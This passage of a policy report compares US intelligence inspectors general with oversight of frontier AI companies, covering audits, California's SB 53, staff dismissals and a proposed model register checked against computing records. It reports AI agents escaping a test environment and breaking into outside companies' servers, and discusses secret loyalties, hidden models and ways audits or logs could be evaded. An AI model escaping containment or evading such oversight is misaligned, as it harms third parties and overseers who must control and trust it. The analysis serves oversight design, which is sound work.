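The IGs ruled 57 of the 61 investigated complaints unsubstantiated and upheld one. That case, at the Defense Intelligence Agency, took 742 days. At least one complaint from 2010 still had no ruling.

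#### Why so few complaints succeeded

The IGs upheld one of the 58 investigated cases they had decided, or about 1.7%. That is a better measure of their rulings than one success in 190, because the 190 include cases they had not decided. The Defense Department's IG, who handles mostly military and civilian cases outside intelligence, upheld about 3% of the nearly 1,400 reprisal cases that office closed in fiscal year 2016. Both rates are very low, and the gap between them is too small to mean much because the first rate rests on a single upheld case.

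Poor investigation explains some of the failures. The inspectors found that the IGs' offices were unsure what standard of proof applied and that most of their manuals barely covered reprisals. Rob Johnson, a former deputy IC IG, said that some offices had not interviewed witnesses they should have. The offices also had little incentive to try harder, because their main measure of success was the money they saved the government, and a successful reprisal claim could cost the government back pay and legal fees.

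Other explanations don't involve bad faith:

- **Complaints that belonged elsewhere.** The CIA's IG sent 21 of the 62 complaints to other offices, mostly the one that handles discrimination.
- **Proof.** A manager seldom writes down that a poor review was revenge. An agency can also defeat a claim by showing that it would have taken the same action anyway.
- **Timing.** The directive came into operation only in mid-2013, so the earliest complaints date from before it applied.
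- **Weak claims.** Some employees who report wrongdoing really do perform badly, and some are mistaken about why they missed a promotion.

The figures cannot show how much each of these mattered. To find out, someone independent would have to reinvestigate a random sample of the rejected complaints. David Colapinto, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, blames the design of the system. In *National Security Whistleblowers* (2018), he argues that agencies will keep clearing themselves until employees can take their claims to a court and jury.

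#### Why the office stopped the inspection

One of the six inspectors was a CIA officer with a reprisal complaint of his own. He sued the CIA two months into the inspection without telling his superiors. When they found out, Wayne Stone, the acting head of the IC IG's office, sent him back to the CIA. The next day, Stone halted the inspection and locked away its files.

The conflict of interest was real, and Johnson agreed that the officer should not have been on the team. But he thought one inspector could hardly have corrupted a report based on numbers that others could check. Stone could have had someone recheck the officer's work and published the rest. Some former officials believed Stone wanted an excuse to suppress the findings.

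There had also been pressure to reach a favourable conclusion. According to a memo of a planning meeting, the IC IG's general counsel wanted a quick report affirming that the directive worked. She thought such a report would help the directive survive the change of president and be a "feather in the cap" for the departing DNI, James Clapper.

The officer's case showed another weakness in the directive. When the court docketed his lawsuit, his complaint had been with the CIA's IG for about 630 days, and the limit was 240. He could not appeal to the IC IG because there was no ruling to appeal. As with the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, an official could block the next step by not making a decision.

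#### Did the offices improve?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined six intelligence IGs' offices, including the IC IG's. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2020) counts 5,794 complaints of all kinds from October 2016 to September 2018, which led to 960 investigations. By August 2019 the offices had closed 91% of those investigations, with average times ranging from 113 to 410 days. The remaining 87 had been open for an average of 589 days.

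Three of the six offices did not consistently record that they had sent reprisal complainants the required notices about their rights and the progress of their cases. GAO made 23 recommendations across the six offices. By November 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's IG had carried out all three it received. As of July 2022, the IC IG, whose job includes tracking whether agencies act on recommendations, had not completed any of the six it received, which it blamed on a shortage of staff and urgent legal work.

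### The finding against George Ellard

The first appeal to reach a panel under the directive was a complaint against George Ellard, who had been the NSA's IG for about nine years. In 2014 Ellard publicly argued that Edward Snowden could have brought him his concerns about surveillance instead of leaking documents.

An NSA employee used the Defense Department IG's hotline to report overspending at a conference in Nashville. John Crane, a former senior official in that IG's office, says that people there revealed the employee's identity to Ellard, then the NSA's IG. According to the complaint, Ellard responded by refusing the employee a job in his own investigations office. Government Executive's *Why the NSA Inspector General Lost His Job (and Wants It Back)* (2016) gives both accounts.

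Four sets of officials then considered the case:

1. **The Defense Department's IG** did not find that Ellard had retaliated.
2. **A panel of the Justice, Treasury and CIA IGs** conducted its own interviews and found in May 2016 that he had. Charles McCullough, the IC IG, withdrew because Ellard had once been his boss. The Project On Government Oversight's *NSA Watchdog Removed for Whistleblower Retaliation* first reported the finding.
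3. **The NSA's director, Mike Rogers,** put Ellard on leave and proposed to dismiss him. Ellard appealed to the Secretary of Defense, Ash Carter, who left office without deciding.
4. **An Assistant Secretary of Defense's office** later rejected the panel's finding, according to a statement by Ellard's lawyer.

The lawyer stated that Ellard had no part in the hiring decision and that the Assistant Secretary's office found the panel's evidence of a motive "circumstantial and speculative" (Libertarian Institute, *The Curious Case Of Ex-NSA Inspector General George Ellard*, 2017). *Why is Mattis Declaring War on Whistleblowers?* (Eddington, 2017) quotes a July 2017 Pentagon statement confirming that Ellard "continues to be employed by NSA". By then he was teaching at the National War College.

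Neither the panel's report nor the Pentagon's memo is public, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. Just Security's *New Case Proves Intelligence Community Whistleblowers Have Protections*, written by two whistleblower lawyers before the reversal, called the panel's finding proof that the protections worked. The case shows that three experienced IGs could investigate for eight months and still only make a recommendation. The directive requires agency heads to consider a panel's recommendation and reply within 90 days, but does not require them to follow it.

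The case may also have made other IGs less willing to use the directive. Irvin McCullough, a whistleblower advocate and the son of the former IC IG, told The Daily Beast that IGs had expected the first case to involve a manager and disliked seeing one of their own accused.

The CIA IG's office, like Ellard's, was accused of retaliation. The Homeland Security Department's IG found that the office had investigated one of its own staff, Andrew Bakaj, in retaliation for his cooperation with the IC IG's office, according to a summary quoted by NTD. Bakaj waited more than five years for his case to be resolved.

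### Who checks the inspectors?

Congress made IGs mainly responsible for overseeing one another. The Integrity Committee of the IGs' council handles non-criminal allegations against IGs and their senior staff. Its members are several IGs and one representative each from the FBI and the Office of Government Ethics. The committee asks another IG's office to investigate, decides whether the evidence supports the allegation, and sends a report to whoever appointed the accused official. That person decides what to do about it.

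The committee's programme manager first discards complaints that are frivolous or outside the committee's remit. The Justice Department then checks the rest for possible crimes, and another agency, the Office of Special Counsel, checks them for unlawful treatment of employees. Each remaining complaint then goes to the committee's members, even if one of those agencies has taken it on. The members can close it, ask for more information or order an investigation.

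GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), released on 15 June, covers October 2020 to March 2025, when the committee received 16,245 complaints, turned 460 into cases and completed 15 investigations. As with the reprisal figures, the drop does not prove neglect, because anyone can complain about anything. But since January 2021 the programme manager alone had decided which complaints were frivolous, although the committee's own standards required a lawyer to check, and nobody knows how many valid complaints were discarded.

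GAO looked closely at five of the investigations:

- **Delay.** The law gives the committee 150 days. The fastest of the five took 427 days and the slowest 1,246.
- **Little supervision.** The offices doing the work failed to send 37 of 90 monthly progress reports. Committee officials said they could not force them to.
- **Unexplained reversals.** In four cases the committee's conclusions differed from the investigators', and its final report did not always explain why. In one, the investigators believed an official had abused their authority, but the committee disagreed without giving a reason.

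GAO picked the five cases by judgement, so they can't represent all 15. But the delays clearly arise because the committee relies on IGs to volunteer staff to investigate their colleagues. It had three full-time employees of its own and a lawyer on loan. An allegation against an intelligence IG could be even harder to assign, because the office that took it might need investigators with the right clearances.

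The council accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations. In July 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) told the council it was considering removing or changing the council's duty to handle these investigations. House Republicans also introduced a bill to abolish the council, according to Government Executive's *Inspectors General*. CREW's *Letter in opposition to the Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General* (2026) points out that the council also sets standards for IGs' work and recommends candidates for IG posts.

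There is a good case for moving the investigations to a body whose members are not the accused person's colleagues. But a body under the President's control would be worse than the present committee, because an administration could use it to investigate a troublesome IG. The 2022 removal rules make that more tempting, since a President can cite an unfinished inquiry when dismissing an IG.

### Why results are uneven

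Managers accept new rules most easily, because a rule doesn't require them to punish a colleague or give up a programme they value. The NSA issued written terms to the staff running Stellar Wind, and the CIA agreed to put the terms of access to shared networks in writing. Some people lost their positions, including Stellar Wind's programme manager. But the most senior official who came close to dismissal over any of these findings was Ellard, an IG, and he stayed on the NSA's payroll.

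Stopping a programme is even harder. Helgerson's report contributed to a pause of a few months at most, which ended once the CIA had new legal approval. An IG's finding that staff broke the rules can help a programme continue by giving its managers a list of faults to correct.

Because these cases are scandals, they probably make IGs look less effective than they are in routine work. A CIA spokesman said in 2007 that Hayden had accepted the vast majority of Helgerson's findings. Also, no one can count the officials who behaved better because they expected an inspection.

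A written record can also matter long after an agency has dealt with it. Helgerson's report had been in the Justice Department's files for five years when Holder read it and reopened the question of prosecution. The CIA had destroyed the interrogation tapes, so without the report he would have had to reconstruct what happened.

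## What do AI companies have now in place of an inspector general?

No frontier AI company is known to have an official who can look into every project and must report to someone outside the company. Companies have boards, safety committees, invited outside evaluators, and a reporting channel required by California law. Researchers have proposed stronger arrangements. How each arrangement compares with the IC IG depends on what the overseer may see, who can appoint and dismiss the overseer, and whether anyone outside the company hears the results.

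### Internal audit

Banks and listed companies have long employed internal auditors to check whether management controls risk as well as it claims. Schuett (2024) was among the first to propose this for AI, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. He builds on a common division of work in which the teams that build and sell a product are responsible for its risks, specialists in areas such as security and compliance advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups. The auditors stay out of daily operations and report to the board of directors instead of the chief executive.

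Schuett thinks such auditors could find weak safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. He concedes that senior managers could capture them, and that the benefits depend on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practices.

Professional standards entitle internal auditors to access any record, system or employee they need. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* keeps that principle but suggests protecting the most dangerous material, such as model weights, with secure rooms and monitored, time-limited sessions. An auditor who has only policies and organisation charts can confirm that a rule exists, but needs interviews and incident records to learn whether anyone follows it, and technical access to test the model itself. An auditor who gets too little access should offer only "limited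 assurance" and explain how the gaps affect the conclusions. This resembles the IC IG's duty to certify whether they had full access, except that the auditor would report to the board.

The head of internal audit proposes an annual plan for the board's approval, whereas the IC IG can open an inquiry without anyone's approval. Auditors usually examine high-risk areas once a year. According to the paper, major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, so a company could release three models between audits. The paper therefore suggests following incidents with quick reviews lasting six to eight weeks, and automating checks on fast-changing controls. It also favours a permanent head of audit who can bring in outside specialists, partly because the most sensitive files could then stay with that one person.

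Under professional standards, the board approves the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit, which gives the head some protection from an angry executive but none from the board.

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring such a function. Its Commitment 8 lets companies choose whether employees or outsiders perform it. Other parts of the code have companies send safety reports on their models to the EU's AI Office, but under this commitment the auditor's findings only have to go to the board or an equivalent body.

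The paper found little evidence that anyone was checking a frontier company's safety controls as a whole at the end of 2025. Companies mostly commissioned outside tests of particular models and obtained security certificates. None appears to have published the charter or findings of an internal audit team.

### Outside audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors from separate organisations to verify AI companies' safety and security claims using non-public information. They argue for auditing the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead. A company might submit its best-behaved public model for audit while its own staff use a riskier version with broader permissions and fewer safeguards.

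They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much to trust an audit.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors see | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, plus limited internal information | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Computing records, samples of logs, decision records and interviews with staff | Sophisticated fraud and hidden training runs |
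| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | The inside of every model, and any area of concern | Tampering with the monitoring tools, or collusion |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware, weights and training data, with inspections at short notice | Unknown methods of evasion |

AAL-3 is the first level at which an auditor's access resembles an IG's. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult to achieve and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. But auditors at both levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. If a chief executive had ordered a secret loyalty, that assumption would be false and the audit could easily miss the loyalty.

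One of the first audits to reach AAL-1, in their view, was METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, written answers, interviews and responses to a checklist of assumptions. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, METR relied mainly on those answers and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them.

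The company hires the auditor and can presumably choose not to hire it again. Brundage and colleagues say today's evaluators depend on "company goodwill". To reduce that dependence, they want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and work on standard terms so that companies cannot seek out a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, no auditor could depend on a single client for its income.

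Boards and executives would receive the full report, regulators would receive it only in some cases, and the public would receive a summary or redacted version. At AAL-3, a separate oversight body would receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. This body is the proposal's closest equivalent to the intelligence committees.

### A board that decides who may use a model

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposed in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies set up two bodies to control models they use only internally. A team of employees would test each model before anyone used it, apply limits on its use, and report to an oversight board. The board would decide whether to allow internal use and which staff could have access.

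This board could review usage every day, audit access permissions, examine system logs and ask outsiders for a further assessment. It would also set up channels for staff to raise concerns.

The company would appoint independent experts to the board, perhaps from an advisory body it already has. Once models became a national security concern, government officials might sit on the board instead. The paper does not say who could dismiss a member, but it warns that an external board is only as strong as its protection from being disbanded or overruled. It points to OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

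Under an "oversight framework", the board could pass test results and usage rules to selected government agencies. The framework is a company document, so the company could presumably rewrite it.

Unlike an IG, the board could say no to a project. But if a model it had approved later caused harm, the board would be examining the results of its own decision. An IG stays out of such decisions partly to avoid this.

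### Outside examiners inside the company

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) reports that in July 2026 outside evaluators were getting access at the company's discretion, under a nondisclosure agreement, and one release at a time. It responds to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. The brokerage industry funds that authority, which oversees the industry under the supervision of a federal agency.

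Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States. But a model that a company never released could escape review. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want agreements that combine funding with access to internal models, and that last several years so that a company could not quietly withdraw. A body with this access to several companies would attract spies even more than an overseer at a single company.

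Companies have since made a more ambitious promise. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with the same level of access as employees, and Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI announced Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four "embedded assessors". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their task as evaluating model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. It also sets out protocols on scope, a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

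The pilot "appears much more restrictive" than Altman's pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and many safety researchers told NPR that it fell far short. Mowshowitz was more positive because he thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners and valuable projects without being forced to act, but he agreed that the pilot did not provide employee-level access. He also noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a set of commitments called the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's September promise.

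OpenAI chose the assessors and signed an agreement with each. It can presumably end those agreements or let them lapse. Unlike an internal auditor, the assessors can publish their findings after a disclosure period. But nothing suggests that they must report to a government body, as an IG must report to Congress.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets the legal minimum for most American frontier companies. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to run an internal channel through which certain employees can report dangers anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done in response.

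At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them, the company does not have to share it with that person. The IC IG's statute has no such exception, which is why the 2025 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard had to pass through her office.

But SB 53 does not require an independent investigator. The company decides who investigates a report, what the investigator may see and whether the investigator keeps their job. Outsiders hear of the report only if the employee goes to them. The law protects employees who report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague covered by the law who has the power to investigate or fix the problem.

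The protection is narrow in two other ways:

- **Who is covered.** The employee's work must involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would usually qualify, but an accountant who noticed unexplained spending on computing might not.
- **What is covered.** The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. That means, broadly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. An engineer who found a secret loyalty would have to connect it to one of these.

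An employee who suffers a reprisal can go to court, which most intelligence employees cannot do. If the employee shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway.

SB 53 also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law exempts both from public records requests. The companies write these reports themselves, whereas an IG can investigate and write an independent one.

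Congress does not appear to have passed a comparable federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect employees and contractors who tell the federal government or their own company about serious dangers from AI. Broader proposals in 2026 included the FRONTIER Act and an unpublished draft by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, but the midterm elections left little time for legislation.

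### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni had earlier helped write Apollo's paper on internal deployment.

The dispute partly concerned an incident in July. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

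OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which summarises that interview, adds that OpenAI did not directly answer when asked which policies the researchers had broken.

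The researchers gave their side in social media posts and in an open letter to three OpenAI bodies with responsibility for safety. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, defend each person's conduct separately:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. He answers that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that the company was still developing its policies while the investigation was going on, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
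- **Wang** says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, she had asked the IT department to remove it, and the department had failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- **Balesni** had been working with people at other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable by humans. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

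All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's models to the news site The Information. They feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut back its work with METR. OpenAI denied abandoning its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Less than six weeks after the letter, it named METR as one of its embedded assessors.

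OpenAI has not published its investigation or identified the information it says the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Records inside OpenAI could probably settle much of the argument, including Wang's request to the IT department, Korbak's messages to METR and the policies in force when he sent them. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, sees the dismissals as proof that self-policing is dangerous. That conclusion is too strong if OpenAI's account is true, because a company with valuable secrets must be able to dismiss people who are careless with them. Either way, OpenAI investigated, judged and punished its own staff, and no independent person is known to have checked the result.

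SB 53 probably would not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR. METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI, so it is not on the law's list of people an employee may safely report to. Korbak also describes the conversations as routine work on an investigation OpenAI had requested, not as complaints about a catastrophic danger. By contrast, the IC IG's statute forbids reprisals against an employee for giving the IG information.

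To cover a case like Korbak's, the protection would have to include ordinary conversations with an evaluator the company has let in, even when the answers embarrass the company. It would also need written rules on what staff may share, agreed before the evaluator starts work. Otherwise a company could invite an evaluator and later punish the employees who were most helpful.

### The arrangements beside the IC IG

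| Arrangement | What it may see | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | Reports outside to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC IG | All relevant records, unless the DNI stops the inquiry | President, with Senate consent | President, after notice to Congress | Intelligence committees |
| Internal audit (mostly proposed) | In principle everything, with limits on technical secrets | Board | Board | Nobody, ordinarily |
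| Outside audit (early stage) | From one system at AAL-1 to the whole company at AAL-3 | Company | Company, by ending the contract | The public in summary; regulators in some cases |
| Apollo's oversight board (proposed) | Usage, logs and test results for internal models | Company, or possibly government | Not specified | Selected government agencies |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors (pilot) | Less than employee-level access, according to critics | OpenAI | Presumably OpenAI | The public, after a disclosure period |
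| SB 53 reporting channel (law) | What employees report and the company chooses to investigate | Company | Company | Nobody, unless the employee goes to the authorities |

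## How would each power and protection carry over to an AI company?

Most of the IC IG's powers would suit an AI company with little change. But the statute has gaps, which a company would inherit if it copied the text word for word. Nobody has to tell the IG that a programme exists, an official can block a request by never answering it, and a person who orders an unlawful dismissal faces almost no consequences. No company or legislature appears to have adopted all the changes proposed here, although several come from published research.

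### Stand-ins for the DNI, the President and Congress

If an AI company copied the statute directly, its chief executive would supervise the overseer, as the DNI supervises the IC IG. The board would appoint and dismiss the overseer, as the President does with the IC IG. The overseer would send its reports to a government body, as the IC IG does to the intelligence committees.

The chief executive is a poor match for the DNI, who mostly coordinates agencies that other people run. A chief executive runs the projects the overseer would inspect. An article in Lawfare proposes internal safety structures that the chief executive does not directly control and that report to the board. An overseer could work the same way, under independent directors who hold no other job at the company.

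The outside body would need staff who can keep the company's secrets, and some power over things the company wants, such as permission to release a model. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes one possible arrangement. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed private auditors who report to federal overseers, but the developers would still do the hiring. The board could nominate an overseer, and the outside body could confirm or reject the nominee, much as the Senate does with the IC IG.

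### Access

The company's access clause would cover every model, training run, fine-tuning job, computing account, internal use log and employee. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. It is included because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, technical staff do it often, and any fine-tuning job could produce a model that ignores the company's rules.

The overseer's remit has to cover every model, including those the company never plans to release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of public models and which insiders may use or develop. It also notes that Anthropic had an early version of its Mythos Preview model in internal use from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. An overseer whose remit began at release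 could not have examined the model during those weeks.

Logs of internal use matter because they can contain evidence that nobody has looked for. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed its own records and, according to Fortune (2026), found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier.

Under the government's clause, secrecy is no ground for refusal "in and of itself", but an official can get around this by adding a second reason. Company managers could cite many, including customer contracts, trade secrets and the security of the weights. The company's rule should therefore list the acceptable reasons, and most of them should limit only how the overseer sees the material. For example, the overseer could examine a model's weights on a company machine but not take a copy away. Perhaps the company should be able to withhold outright only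 its lawyers' advice about a dispute with the overseer.

An overseer's right to read logs is of little use if the person under investigation can edit them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, warn that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They recommend storage that nobody can rewrite and a rule that more than one person must approve changes to training data. The logs the overseer reads need the same protection. The system should also record what the overseer's staff open, because a spy in that office could see everything.

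### A register of every model

The company version would add the duty of disclosure that the IC IG's statute lacks, in the form of a register of every model.

Each entry would state which earlier model the new one came from, who asked for it and why, what data went into it, who may use it, which safeguards it lacks, and how much computing time it took, in processor-hours. The company's software should create the entry when a job starts, since busy engineers forget to fill in forms.

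The entry should also contain a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file of weights. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches. Davidson and colleagues suggest taking the fingerprint straight after training and keeping copies in several safe places. Banerjee and Aarne recommend similar checks to catch anyone swapping an approved model for an altered one. This works much less well during training, when the weights change constantly and saving every step would take a vast amount of storage. A matching fingerprint also proves only that nobody has changed the model since it was registered, so a model that already had a secret loyalty by then would still pass.

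Delaney and colleagues advise companies to concentrate their risk reports on the most dangerous internal model. That is sensible for a document a regulator has to read, but the register has to be complete, because anyone hiding a model would call it low-risk. To keep the register manageable, a team could enter a week of small experiments as one batch.

### Checking the register against computing records

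An executive can leave a model off the register, but training and running the model still uses computing time. The overseer can therefore compare the computing time the register accounts for with the total the company used.

Researchers who study how countries might verify a treaty on AI call this compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the basic calculation, which subtracts declared and verified work from total capacity to see whether enough is left for a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes receipts for every job, which should add up to the data centre's full capacity. Both proposals have to work between parties that hide their code from each other. A company overseer has an easier task because they could open the job records.

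Those records should come from several places that no single manager controls:

- The scheduling software records which job ran on which processors.
- Electricity meters show whether the processors were busy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests fitting them to each server's power supply, with seals and cameras to reveal tampering.
- Invoices show computing that the company rented elsewhere, which its own meters would miss.

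The totals will rarely match exactly, even in an honest company. Jobs crash, processors sit reserved but idle, and some do work unrelated to AI. The gap can be far larger if the overseer counts calculations instead of hours. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run that a company declares as 10^25 operations might have taken 1.5 × 10^25. Hours are a cruder measure, but the industry already bills by them. The overseer would learn what gap is normal for each cluster of processors and investigate any month when the gap is unusual.

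A perfect match can also be misleading, because someone could book a secret job to an approved project. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) makes the general point that a power meter alone cannot confirm that the declared work ran. The overseer would have to rerun parts of randomly chosen declared jobs, or ask the engineers named in an entry whether it describes what they did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a similar check by employees, but concedes that a company with loyal, compartmented staff might get all of them to lie.

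### Refusals

If an AI company copied this clause from the intelligence agencies, its chief executive could forbid an inquiry to protect the company's "vital interests", which might include anything that could lower the share price. A careful chief executive would avoid a formal ban, because it requires an explanation within seven days, and would vaguely promise an answer instead.

The repaired rule would treat every refusal as formal:

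1. The company must answer a request within five days. Silence counts as a refusal by the head of the project, unless the overseer has agreed to more time.
2. A refusal must be in writing, identify the records, give one of the permitted reasons and carry the name of the person who decided.
3. The overseer, not management, sends it to the outside body within seven days.
4. The outside body has another seven days to accept or reject the reason. If it rejects the reason, the company has three days to open the records.

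The chief executive would have no power to stop an inquiry. The independent directors could suspend one for up to 30 days, on the same terms as any other refusal.

The named person matters because otherwise delays happen without anyone deciding on them, as in the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard. A manager who has to sign a refusal, and knows that a regulator will read it within days, may well decide that the file isn't too sensitive to share.

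Short deadlines could flood the outside body with trivial disputes, especially in the first months. The overseer's power to grant extensions should prevent most of these disputes.

### Certificates and urgent reports

A company overseer should certify every three months, twice as often as the IC IG, whether access was complete. Developers are already expected to report on the risks of internal use at about that interval under California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act. The certificate should go to the directors and the outside body on the same day, so that no executive can hold it back. It should state what share of computing time the office matched to the register, and list each refusal and late answer. Without these details, a reader could not tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. Delaney and colleagues want companies to explain any evidence they leave out of a risk report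 for the same reason.

An executive should sign a second statement that the register is complete. The overseer cannot honestly confirm this, because the company may have models it has not disclosed, but someone in management can. A law could punish an executive who signs a false statement.

Some of the material in the overseer's reports would help a thief, so the reports could have a separate confidential annex. Delaney and colleagues recommend such an annex for details of how a company guards against its own insiders.

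Some problems need to be reported before the next quarterly certificate. When the IC IG discovers a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the U.S. Code requires an immediate report to the DNI, who then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. Seven days is too long if an AI system is copying itself out of the company. For a government-run AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, which carries urgent intelligence warnings to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. A company overseer should have a similar channel to the outside body that doesn't go through any executive.

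### Complaints

If an AI company copied the procedure, both the ordinary and direct routes for complaints would go through the chief executive, who could then delay a complaint about themselves.

To fix this, the overseer would bypass executives and send every complaint directly to the outside body within 14 days, with an opinion on whether it appears credible. The overseer would tell management only what it needs to know to respond. Anyone named in a complaint would have no part in handling it. If the complaint concerned the overseer, the employee could take it straight to the outside body.

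The security instructions should be written before anyone needs them. The company and the outside body could agree on a secure room and on what an employee may bring there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would let employees describe a suspected violation and say where to look, but not take models, data or code with them.

The same paper suggests a way to hide who is complaining. The company would regularly send all the relevant employees to an office that the inspectors control, for visits of equal length, so a colleague watching the door couldn't tell who had complained.

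The IC IG must not reveal a complainant's identity without consent unless disclosure is unavoidable, and the company rule should keep that protection. But in a team of four, the manager may easily guess who complained. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving dissenting staff a surrogate to argue their case, which would help them stay anonymous while someone resolves the complaint.

Outside assessors should also be able to use the route. An article in Tech Policy Press calls for a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. OpenAI's dispute with Tomek Korbak suggests that employees who answer an assessor's questions need the same protection.

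### Removal

In 2025, the President ignored the federal rule requiring 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general. A company's board could ignore a copy of that rule just as easily, so the company version needs consequences that don't depend on a judge being willing to reinstate the overseer.

One consequence is automatic reinstatement, through the kind of clause that Congress could also write for IGs, making a dismissal without proper notice void.

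The other is a halt on listed decisions. While the overseer is improperly shut out, the company could not release a new model, give more people access to its most capable one, or delete logs. Urgent security fixes would be exempt. The company would bear the consequences of its breach, and they would grow each day. The overseer could not use the halt to block a release indefinitely, because the company could end it at any time by restoring access.

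The clause on who succeeds the overseer should expressly cover dismissal, which the IC IG's clause does not. The overseer would name a deputy from the office in advance to take over, with the outside body's approval, so the board could not install a friendly company lawyer instead.

Sometimes an overseer really will be untrustworthy. If the board suspects the overseer of leaking, it should be able to ask the outside body to suspend them immediately, and the deputy should take over the same day. Letting the board suspend the overseer on its own would recreate the broad exception for threats in the IC IG's statute.

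A legislature could probably also go further than the federal rule and require good cause for removing a company overseer, as the law already does for the Postal Service's IG. The Supreme Court has objected to limits on dismissal because of the President's constitutional powers, which a company's board does not have.

### A hypothetical case: the missing 6,000 hours

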